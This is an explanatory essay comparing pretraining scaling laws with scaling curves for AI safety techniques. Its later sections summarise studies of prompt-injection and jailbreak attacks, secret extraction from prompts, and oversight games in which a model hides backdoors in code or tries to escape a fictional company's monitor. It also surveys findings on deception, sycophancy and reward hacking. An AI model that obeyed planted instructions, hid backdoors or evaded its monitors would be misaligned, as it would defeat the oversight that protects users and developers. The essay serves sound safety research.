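# Scaling curves for AI safety techniques and the pretraining laws they imitate

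## What a pretraining scaling law is and what supports it

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a measured quantity to a resource such as model size, data or compute. The best-known examples concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They relate a model's prediction error in pretraining to the number of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the amount of text it trains on, and the amount of arithmetic that training takes. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to continue text from websites, books and code. The largest pretraining runs are so expensive that a developer usually gets one attempt, so a formula that forecasts the result from cheap small runs is useful.

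Safety researchers now draw similar plots. A safety curve is a plot or fit of a safety measurement against scale, offered as evidence about a safety technique. For example, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fits power laws to the error of probes, which are small classifiers that monitor a model by reading its internal activations. How useful such a curve is as evidence depends on whether it shares the properties that made the pretraining laws work.

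### Loss, power laws and fits

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model repeatedly assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the token that did come next would have received a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the true token, so the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 4.61 for 0.01, and zero for 1. The average penalty over a text is the cross-entropy, measured in nats. Pretraining loss is the cross-entropy of the model's next-token predictions on held-out text, meaning text kept out of training. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has a loss of about 10.8 nats, while the large models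 of the early 2020s had losses somewhere near 2.

A power law is a relation of the form $y = a \cdot x^b$. Whenever $x$ doubles, $y$ changes by the same factor, $2^b$, wherever on the curve one starts. Taking logarithms of both sides gives $\log y = \log a + b \log x$, so a power law is a straight line on a plot whose axes are both logarithmic, and the exponent $b$ is the slope of that line. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found such a line for loss against parameter count $N$, provided that the model has plenty of data:

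$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, so halving the loss this way takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. The improvement is slow, but a lab can plan around it because the rate is steady.

Fitting a scaling law means choosing the constants that bring its formula as close as possible to the measured points. Extrapolation means using the fitted formula to predict a value outside the measured range. Most of a scaling law's practical value and most of its risk come from extrapolation.

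### The floor under the loss

A pure power law approaches zero as $N$ grows, but the loss on real text cannot, because some of it is unpredictable. Dozens of continuations are reasonable after "she opened the letter and", for example, and no amount of training lets a model determine which one the writer chose.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) expresses the cross-entropy of any model as the sum of two quantities. The first is the conditional entropy of the text, the uncertainty about the next token that would remain even for a predictor with the true probabilities. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra penalty for using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree, so training can lower the loss towards the entropy of the text but not below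 it. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) calls the entropy the irreducible loss and the divergence the reducible loss.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the floor into their formula, which has become the standard one:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the irreducible loss. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the penalty for a finite model, because even a perfectly trained network of $N$ parameters falls short of the true probabilities. The term $B/D^{\beta}$ is the penalty for finite training, because the network takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast these penalties shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The published constants are $E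 = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the parameter term is $406.4 / (7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}$, which is 406.4 divided by about 4,870, or 0.083. The data term is $410.7 / (1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}$, which is 410.7 divided by about 2,520, or 0.163. Adding the floor brings the total to 1.94 nats. The floor makes up about 87 percent of this loss. The other 0.25 nats are reducible, and two thirds of that comes from the limited data. A loss of 1.94 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 6.9 equally likely tokens at each step, compared with 5.4 for the floor alone.

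Hoffmann's team at DeepMind trained the model just described and named it Chinchilla. The table compares the formula's values for Chinchilla with those for Gopher, an earlier and larger DeepMind model, and for a model at the bottom of the range the team studied.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Floor | Parameter term | Data term | Loss | Reducible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest scale | 70 million | 5 billion | 1.69 | 0.874 | 0.790 | 3.35 | 50% |
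| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 | 15% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 13% |

Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla, but its predicted loss is higher because nearly all of its remaining error comes from the data term, which adding parameters does not reduce.

The floor is a fitted constant, and nobody has measured the entropy of text independently to this precision. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) refitted the same formula to data reconstructed from the original plots and got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69. Their constants give Chinchilla a loss of 1.97 nats, close to the earlier figure, but only 0.16 of that is reducible, about a third less than in the original fit.

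An exponent also means something different when the formula includes a floor. Total loss then curves on logarithmic axes, and only the reducible part can follow a straight line. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys exponents and reports that nearly all studies that leave out the floor find that loss falls with compute at an exponent of about 0.05, while the Chinchilla constants give about 0.154 for the reducible loss. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 11 percent of the total loss under the first exponent and about 30 percent of the reducible loss under the second. These figures describe much the same progress, and readers need the formula to tell which loss an exponent refers to.

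Leaving out the floor causes little error within the measured range but a good deal beyond it. The formula for $L(N)$ above gives a loss of about 1.4 nats at a trillion parameters, below the 1.7 nats that Kaplan and colleagues very roughly guessed for the entropy of text. In one test in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for a model with 12 billion parameters. That error is twice Chinchilla's entire reducible loss.

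### How researchers fitted the laws and tested them

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained Transformers, the network design behind most large language models. The models had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the training sets had from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The team measured loss on 660 million tokens of the same kind of text, held out from training. Loss followed power laws in parameters, data and compute, across six orders of magnitude in parameters and eight in compute. Loss on books, Wikipedia and a general crawl of the web was higher by a roughly constant amount, and fell in parallel with loss on the original kind of text.

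They also varied the shape of the networks and found that, at a fixed parameter count, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. This matters because, if shape had affected the loss much, a line fitted to small models would have been poor evidence about large models with a different shape.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their fits that developers with more compute should use most of it to train a larger model and only a little to train on more data. Developers followed this advice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter.

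Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues studied the same question with more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split between parameters and data in three ways. First, they trained each model size for four different lengths of time and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each, and found the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted the formula with the floor to the final losses of all these runs. All three methods gave roughly the same result, that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

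Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the difference between their results and those of the 2020 paper to its learning-rate schedule, the plan by which the size of each parameter update shrinks over a run. The 2020 paper used the same schedule for every model, regardless of the amount of data. The loss partway through such a run is higher than a shorter run with a properly matched schedule would reach, so training on less data looked less effective than it was. The paper's advice on how to allocate compute was wrong even though its curves were very clean.

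The teams also differed in what they held out. The Chinchilla study used smoothed training loss, which is legitimate here because a model that sees each passage about once meets every passage as new text, so its training loss is an unbiased estimate of its test loss. The harder check was extrapolating to Gopher's compute budget, which was about 190 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets. The fits put the best model for that budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The team trained Chinchilla at the top of that range, and it beat Gopher on every part of a large collection of text-prediction tests and by 67.6 to 60.0 percent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. This confirmed a ranking between two models, which is a weaker test than forecasting an exact loss. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at that scale.

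The best-known forecast of an exact loss is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The team fitted $L(C) = aC^b + c$, a power law in compute $C$ with a floor $c$, to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the prediction shortly after the large run started, without using any partial results from it. The test text came from the company's own code, which was not in the training set. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy", and the plotted runs span about ten orders of magnitude in compute. The design is the right one because it held out the large model as well as the text, but outsiders cannot redo the fit because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or training compute.

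Later papers report similar checks in more detail. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a law in particle physics that was fitted to 136 combinations of model size and compute budget, then tested on five larger models trained afterwards. The measured losses fell within 0.66 percent of the predicted ones, with a mean error of 0.26 percent. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* reports a similar test on 245 runs from the Chinchilla study, in which a power law fitted to models of up to 4 billion parameters predicted the losses of 24 larger ones with a mean error of 1.34 percent.

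A forecast's error looks smaller as a percentage of total loss because most of that loss is irreducible. At Chinchilla's scale, an error of 1 percent in the total is about 8 percent of the reducible loss. Many extrapolations are also less accurate than these. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found no consensus on how far beyond its data a scaling law stays accurate.

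### Three supports

These laws do not follow from any accepted theory, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that without one it is difficult to know when to trust them. The case for extrapolating is therefore empirical, and it rests on three features of the pretraining work that a safety curve may not share.

Part of the support for a pretraining law comes from the number of runs and the range they cover. Over a narrow range, almost any smooth curve looks straight on logarithmic axes, and a handful of points cannot distinguish a power law from other formulas. Many runs over a wide range are more likely to expose a wrong formula. Low measurement noise also helps. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing the random seed shifts the loss by about 0.02 nats, while under their law doubling the parameters lowers it by about 0.12 even at the top of their range. Safety studies seldom have comparable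 data. Among the closest analogues that *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews, most use two to five model sizes or mix models from different families.

Pretraining scaling laws are also supported by the fact that the loss still has considerable room to fall. Cross-entropy loss has a floor well above zero. It is often called "unbounded", in contrast to a metric with a fixed minimum and maximum, such as a failure rate between 0 and 100 percent, but it is unbounded only above, because a model can put arbitrarily little probability on the true token. Since training lowers the loss, the relevant quantity is how much reducible loss, the part above the floor, remains over the range of interest, and how large that is relative to the noise. Using the published constants, the reducible loss falls from 1.66 nats at the smallest scale in the table to 0.25 at Chinchilla's, nearly a factor of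 seven. Another tenfold increase in compute, split well between parameters and data, would reduce it by about another 0.07 nats. That is still several times the seed noise found in the 2020 study, though the margin is thinner with the higher floor estimated by Besiroglu and colleagues.

A metric is saturated when it is so near its limit that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. Suppose one model fails on one harmful prompt in 1,000 and another on one in 10,000. On a test of 200 prompts, both will show zero failures about four times in five, which hides a tenfold difference in failure rate. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, for example, had to construct six new datasets because the existing ones were "either limited in scale or already saturated".

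The remaining support is that researchers measure the same quantity the model is trained to reduce, cross-entropy. This is easy to overlook because it happens automatically in pretraining. The test text is new, but the task is the same as in training. In *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that researchers widely fit their laws to training cross-entropy itself.

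Safety researchers rarely have this advantage. They care about a target property, such as honest behavior in deployment, which no one can observe in full before the model is in use. They instead plot a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target property, such as the share of test questions on which the model contradicts its own earlier answer, or the score that a second model gives to its replies. A curve through these numbers is a law about the proxy. Applying it to the target property requires a further argument, which must also hold at the larger scale, where a more capable model may have learned to do well on the test without having the property.

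Pretraining loss measures text prediction, so it is also a proxy for what customers pay for, such as working code and correct answers. The 2020 paper listed as an open problem whether lower loss would improve performance on tasks people care about. The pretraining laws are best supported as claims about loss.

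## What safety curves put on their axes

A pretraining law plots loss against parameters, data or compute. Safety curves vary more, with horizontal axes that include model size, the compute a model uses for each answer, the resources that go into a safety technique, and the difference in ability between two models. The claim that a technique "scales" can therefore mean different things, some of which matter much more than others to someone deciding whether to adopt it.

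### Three questions behind "it scales"

The claim may be an answer to any of these questions:

1. Does a safety property improve as models grow, while the technique and the spending on it stay fixed?
2. Does the technique work better on a given model when developers spend more on it?
3. As models grow, does the spending needed to hold a fixed level of safety grow no faster than the budget?

An invented formula shows how the answers are related. Let $f$ be the rate at which a model fails a safety test, $N$ its size and $s$ the spending on the technique, and suppose that, while $f$ is small,

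$$f = \frac{k\,N^{c}}{s^{b}}$$

At fixed spending, failures become more common as models grow if $c$ is positive, and rarer if $c$ is negative. The exponent $b$ sets how much extra spending helps on any one model. Solving for the spending that holds the failure rate at a target $f^*$ gives

$$s = \left(\frac{k}{f^*}\right)^{1/b} N^{c/b}$$

so the required spending grows with model size at an exponent of $c/b$, which neither $c$ nor $b$ reveals alone.

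*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* calls the required spending the alignment burden and writes it as $B(N) = aN^{\alpha}$. If the safety budget grows in proportion to $N$, the technique takes a growing share of it only when $\alpha$ is above 1. In the invented formula, $c = 0.2$ and $b = 0.4$ give $\alpha = 0.5$. A model 100 times larger then needs 10 times the spending, so the technique's share of the budget falls to a tenth of what it was, even though larger models fail more often when spending is fixed. Raising $c$ to 0.5 gives $\alpha = 1.25$, and the larger model needs about 316 times the spending, which roughly triples the share. Because $b$ is the same in both cases, money is equally effective on any single model.

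A funder choosing a technique for future models mostly needs to know how the required spending grows with model size, because those models will probably be larger than the ones researchers can test now. More spending must also help on today's models, but a technique can meet this condition and still become unaffordable. Better results on larger models are weak evidence for a technique unless the plot also includes the same models without it. Larger models may do better on the test simply because they are more capable, and that improvement would happen without any funding.

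Most published curves have model size or spending on the axis and do not measure how required spending grows. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* found no earlier paper that measured this growth directly, and it reports some first measurements.

### Model size

Two early papers from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put model size on the axis. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained seven language models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times larger than the last. The technique they tested took very little compute. They put a prompt of about 4,600 words before the model's input, made up of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They then measured how often a model gave the better of two replies a higher probability, using about 200 pairs they had written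 to cover helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a miscellaneous category.

Larger models scored somewhat better even without the prompt. The team had not tried to separate alignment from general ability when writing the pairs, so part of the improvement with size did not depend on the safety technique. The prompt raised scores further and made them rise faster with size, and this difference between the two curves is the evidence about the technique.

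The two curves ran in opposite directions on toxicity, which the team measured by having the models continue 1,000 text fragments and scoring the results with an automated detector. Toxicity rose steadily with model size when the models had no prompt, but appeared to fall with size when they had one. Whether growth seems to worsen or reduce toxicity therefore depends on which models are plotted.

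Askell and colleagues also asked people to compare models head to head, and converted about 6,000 comparisons into Elo scores. In this rating system, which is also used in chess, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64 percent of the time. The scores rose linearly with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed up to 52 billion. The team did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the raters, who had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. If they were right, the curve flattened because the raters missed a real difference between the models, and it would be wrong to conclude that further scale had stopped helping.

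Four months later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied a more expensive technique across the same range of sizes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of replies, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to write replies that the preference model scores highly. For data on helpfulness, the share of human choices that the preference model predicted correctly roughly followed

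$$\text{Accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{8 \times 10^{4}}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in the preference model and $D$ is the size of the dataset. This is not a power law, because accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time $P$ or $D$ doubles instead of changing by a fixed factor. If the logarithms are natural ones, a tenfold larger model adds about 1.6 percentage points and ten times the data adds about 3.5. The formula has one term for model growth and another for spending on the technique, and the team wanted it for a practical reason, to decide whether to collect more data or train larger models.

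The formula did not fit a second dataset, in which people had compared summaries of text. On that dataset, accuracy changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion, and the team could not describe the pattern with a simple trend. They guessed that the pattern was related to the 6-billion-parameter model that had generated the data.

RLHF made the small models worse at standard language tests, but it made the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models better at the same tests when the prompt contained no worked examples. Bai and colleagues warned that extrapolating naively from alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions.

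### Compute spent on each answer

Inference compute is the compute a model uses while answering. Reasoning models use more of it because they write out intermediate steps before the final answer, and developers can adjust how long they reason. A curve over inference compute shows how a fixed model's results change as it uses more compute. Curves for sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild a model's internal activations from a few active components, also show the effect of more compute, but that compute is used to train the autoencoder.

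In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer. An attack is an input designed to make a model break its instructions or its developer's policies. The researchers did not train the models against the attacks they studied. They usually measured the attack success rate, the share of samples in which the attacker got the intended result. On arithmetic problems that came with a passage the model was told to ignore, this rate fell toward zero as inference compute grew, for any fixed amount of attacker effort. It reached zero in most settings of a task in which the model read a web page containing hostile instructions.

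The study also included a trial with 40 human testers, who attacked o1-preview at five levels of inference compute without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between hardly differed, at 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9. The team then tried each successful prompt at the other levels. These transferred attacks worked 36 percent of the time at the lowest level, 30 percent at the next, and 21, 20 and 19 percent at the top three. Each rate comes from 80 prompts, so a rate near 20 percent has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the top three levels. The lowest level was clearly the weakest, but the levels are only numbered, with no amounts of compute given, so the results don't determine the shape of a curve.

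More reasoning did not help on every task. On requests for potentially harmful information, an automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of compute. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity about what counted as a violation, since the grader sometimes marked replies as failures even though the model's own policies allowed them. They may well be right, but then the cleanest curves come from tasks with artificial, unambiguous rules, and real safety policies are seldom so clear. The benefit was also an average over many answers. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often on answers that had used unusually large amounts of compute than on typical ones.

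The paper contrasts these results with pretraining, where enormous increases in scale had brought little robustness without special training against attacks. Robustness can therefore improve well with more inference compute but poorly with model scale, so whether "robustness scales" is true depends on the axis. The team acknowledged that critics might call their result "safetywashing", the presentation of capability gains as safety progress, because longer reasoning also improves general performance. They replied that earlier work had found that robustness on similar datasets fell as capabilities rose. They also noted that they had covered only a limited range of compute.

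Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens, cutting the model off at the budget or prompting it to continue if it stopped early. As the budget grew, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35 percent of instructions planted in its input to about 75 percent, and its success at keeping a secret in its prompt rose from about 60 to 80 percent. The models improved on planted instructions mainly because their prompts explicitly told them to ignore such instructions, and longer reasoning gave them more opportunity to apply that rule. Refusal of harmful requests hardly changed at any budget, as in the OpenAI study.

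Wu and colleagues then changed what counted as a failure. In the earlier experiments, only the final answer counted, which is appropriate when the developer hides the reasoning from users. If attackers can read the reasoning, a secret that appears there has leaked even when the final answer is safe. When they also counted failures in the reasoning, the trend reversed, and a 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90 percent at 100 tokens to below 20 percent at 16,000.

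Probability explains part of this reversal. If every token of reasoning has at least a chance $p$ of containing forbidden material, the chance that it appears somewhere in $L$ tokens is at least $1-(1-p)^L$. With $p$ at one in 10,000, that is about 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000. The team cautioned that whether forbidden material in the reasoning causes practical harm depends on what the attacker wants. Even so, both analyses used the same models and horizontal axis, and the slope changed sign with the definition of failure.

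How much a model gains from extra inference compute also depends on how it was trained. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that additional compute helps most when the model is already robust, and that differences in model size do not explain the pattern. The paper's hypothesis is that a model can follow its safety instructions more easily on attacked inputs whose components resemble its training data. If so, even light training on attacked data should make inference compute more effective. A funder who saw a steep curve for a model with such training could not expect the same gains from a model without it.

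### The gap between overseer and overseen

In scalable oversight, weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Some researchers who study it put the difference in ability between the two systems on the axis, to find out how large it can become before supervision fails. This is similar to asking whether safety spending keeps up with model growth, with the overseer's ability in place of spending.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) represents oversight as games between a Guard and a Houdini that tries to defeat it. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In Debate, two debaters defend opposite answers to a question and a judge, the Guard, picks one. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to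 stop it, and a third model narrates events and decides who wins. The study used 14 language models, but one was not used in Debate and a different one was not used in Wargames.

For each game, the team recorded how often each model won as Guard against each model as Houdini. They then gave every model two Elo scores for that game, $E_G$ for its play as Guard and $E_H$ for its play as Houdini. The scores imply a probability that the Guard wins:

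$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

The Guard has an even chance of winning when the scores are equal, and a 1 in 11 chance when the Houdini leads by 400 points. All the scores were fitted together to minimize the cross-entropy between these predicted win rates and the observed ones. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding the same number to every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

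The next step was to relate skill at the game to general ability. For general ability, written $g$, the team used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot replies. They assumed that a model's score in a game follows a line with a flat stretch at each end:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + m\,(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

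Below a general Elo of $g_1$, a model is too weak to play competently. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each point of general Elo adds $m$ points of game Elo. Above $g_2$, further ability brings no benefit, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. The team checked for this shape in a simple counting game and found it, with some deviations among the weaker models.

In other games the tested models might not reach either flat stretch, so the team compared the full curve with a straight line and with versions flat at only one end. They chose the version with the lowest Akaike information criterion, $2k - 2\ln\hat{L}$, where $k$ is the number of fitted constants and $\hat{L}$ is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. An extra constant lowers the criterion only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1.

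The slopes differed between games. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters, and in Wargames the Guard had a similar advantage. In Mafia, both roles improved with general ability, but the villagers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, the attackers, called Houdinis, gained more from general ability than the Guards did. This is less alarming than the slope suggests, because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no better at escaping detection.

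Engels and colleagues used these lines to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. Suppose a Houdini is 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability, their scores in the game are equal, and both slopes are 1. Overseeing the Houdini directly succeeds half the time. With an intermediate model 200 points above the first Guard, there are two games, and the Guard in each has a 200-point advantage and wins with probability 0.76, which gives 0.58 overall. Intermediate steps help here because the game favors the Guard when the players are equally capable.

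With the best number of steps, the estimated success rates at a gap of 400 points were 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 for Mafia, 10.0 for Backdoor Code and 9.4 for Wargames. The Debate figure is close to the 50 percent a judge would get by guessing. All four figures are extrapolations, because the models' Arena ratings ran from 1103 to 1377 and no pair was more than 274 points apart. The estimates assume that the fitted slopes continue beyond the data without flattening. The team also noted that Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of general ability, and that the Houdinis were deceptive only because a prompt told them to be.

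### How the curves compare

The table sets these curves beside the Chinchilla study of pretraining loss.

| Source | Horizontal axis | Metric | Bounds of the metric | Number of points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Parameters and training tokens | Pretraining loss | Floor at the entropy of text, no ceiling | Over 400 runs | 70 million to 16 billion parameters (about 230-fold); 5 to 500 billion tokens |
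| Askell and colleagues | Parameters | Accuracy on about 200 pairs of replies | 0–100%, with 50% from guessing | 7 model sizes | 13 million to 52 billion (4,000-fold) |
| Askell and colleagues | Parameters | Elo from human raters | None | 5 model sizes | 197 million to 52 billion (about 260-fold) |
| Bai and colleagues | Parameters | Accuracy at predicting human choices | 0–100%, with 50% from guessing | 7 model sizes | 13 million to 52 billion (4,000-fold) |
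| Zaremba and colleagues, human trial | Inference compute | Success rate of transferred attacks | 0–100% | 5 levels | Levels numbered 1 to 5 |
| Wu and colleagues | Reasoning tokens | Share of attacks resisted | 0–100% | 12 models, each at several budgets | 100 to 16,000 tokens (160-fold) |
| Engels and colleagues | General Elo | Game Elo, computed from win rates | None for Elo, 0–100% for win rates | 13 or 14 models per game | 274 Elo points |

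The Anthropic papers covered a wider range of model sizes than the Chinchilla study, but with far fewer data points, and most of their metrics had a ceiling. The oversight study had twice as many models, but they spanned only 274 Elo points, which means the strongest would beat the weakest about 83 percent of the time.

Whether safety improves with model size also depends on the risk. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* surveys published trends in seven categories and lists both improving and worsening results in five of them: jailbreaks (attacks that bypass a model's safety training), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), truthfulness, deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the training objective). In one study, models trained with RLHF became harder for human testers to attack between 2.7 and 52 billion parameters, while another study found no relation between size and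 resistance to jailbreaks from 7 to 70 billion. Reward-model overoptimization, in which training raises a model's score without a matching gain in quality, depended only weakly on the size of the model being trained, but that comparison included just two sizes.

The other two categories each have results in only one of these directions. Larger models were more susceptible to poisoned training data, while the alignment tax, the general ability that a model loses through safety training, was smaller in larger models or showed no dependence on size. Opposite trends can also appear within one set of models. According to a preprint in the survey, visual sycophancy rose from 72.4 to 95.3 percent between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of image and text models, while reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5 to 4.7 percent. Attack success also tends to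 rise along regular curves, but these curves track attackers' effort rather than model size.

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different techniques. In one result in the survey's truthfulness row, the largest pretrained models were the least truthful. In another, from Askell and colleagues, larger models with the prompt were more accurate on the same kind of question. Most of these comparisons use two to five model sizes, which is enough to show a direction over the sizes tested. But two sizes cannot show whether a trend is leveling off or about to reverse, as the effect of RLHF on performance did between Anthropic's small and large models.

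## Why the format persuades researchers and funders

Safety curves attract funders even when they don't show how the required spending grows with model size. Part of their appeal is justified, because a curve contains information that a single test result lacks. The rest comes from the reputation of the pretraining laws and the look of the plot, neither of which is evidence about the technique.

### What a curve adds to a single result

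Suppose a technique costing $100,000 reduces a model's failure rate to 8 percent. A funder cannot tell from this result alone what another $900,000 would buy. If the failure rate follows a power law in spending with an exponent of −0.3, the extra $900,000 halves the rate to 4 percent, and a further $9 million halves it again to 2 percent. The funder can then decide whether a 2 percent failure rate is worth $10 million in total.

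Curves also let a funder compare techniques at equal cost. The table adds a hypothetical technique B, which starts at 16 percent but improves faster, with an exponent of −0.5.

| Spending | Failure rate with A | Failure rate with B |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 8.0% | 16.0% |
| $1 million | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| $3.2 million | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| $10 million | 2.0% | 1.6% |

Someone who saw only the results at $100,000 would choose technique A, but technique B is better for every budget above $3.2 million. The comparison is fair only if it includes all the costs and the researchers tuned both techniques equally well. Uneven tuning contributed to Kaplan and colleagues' bad advice on pretraining.

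A curve can also commit its author to a prediction that might fail. "Our technique scales" is compatible with almost any later result, but a formula with published constants gives a number for the next model, and anyone who trains that model can check it. OpenAI took this risk when it forecast GPT-4's loss. A researcher who fits a curve to all the available points and stops there risks much less, since nothing can contradict the fit until someone runs a larger experiment. Many safety curves are fitted this way, including the oversight estimates from Engels and colleagues.

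All three advantages depend on the curve being roughly right outside the measured range. They are good reasons to want a scaling curve for a safety technique, but they don't make any particular curve trustworthy.

### The authority of the pretraining laws

A plot that looks like a pretraining law can benefit from the laws' reputation without having earned it. Much of that reputation comes from what people built by relying on the laws. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) recounts that several of the company's future founders developed scaling laws in 2019 and showed that more parameters and data made models "smarter in a predictable way". The same team then led the training of GPT-3, a model with over 173 billion parameters, "justified in part by these results", and a footnote adds that the laws "provided a justification for the expenditure".

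In the footnote, Anthropic gives a second motive for GPT-3, besides the curves. The team wanted AI systems that could read and write, because such systems would be easier to use in experiments on human values.

Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 scaling paper and one of Anthropic's founders, described the laws in nearly the same words in a written statement on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website, so this account has reached policymakers as well as researchers. A funder who knows it may hope that funding work on a safety curve early will lead to similar success.

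But the forecasts that succeeded were about loss, and Anthropic is open about how much judgment it takes to go further. In another footnote in *Core views*, it attributes most of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to about 250 times more compute, and guesses that the best models of 2023 used 50 times as much compute as GPT-3. It then projects roughly another 1,000-fold increase over five years. Many people at the company felt that a jump of that size could bring human-level performance on most tasks. Anthropic called this step "informed intuition" and said that most of its internal disagreement was about it. Accordingly, it concluded only that there was a more than 10 percent likelihood that developers would build broadly human-level AI within a decade.

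So even in the case that made scaling laws famous, the argument went from a measured quantity to one that nobody had plotted. Arguments based on safety curves usually have to do the same, starting from weaker measurements.

In *Core views*, Anthropic says one reason to do safety research on large models is to learn how safety methods and properties change with scale, but it does not claim that safety techniques obey scaling laws. In the best case, it hopes to build quantitative models of how tendencies such as deception vary with scale, so that researchers can anticipate a sudden failure.

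The same document contains a reason to distrust such models. Anthropic describes a range of scenarios, from optimistic ones in which existing techniques are nearly sufficient to pessimistic ones in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. It warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, researchers could measure the same smooth improvement in either case, and they could not tell from a curve fitted to today's models which scenario they were in.

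### The argument that safety should scale with compute

Jesse Hoogland, an AI safety researcher, made a more principled case for techniques that improve with scale in *The Sweet Lesson* (2025). The title plays on *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Hoogland concluded from this that solutions to AI safety should also improve as compute grows.

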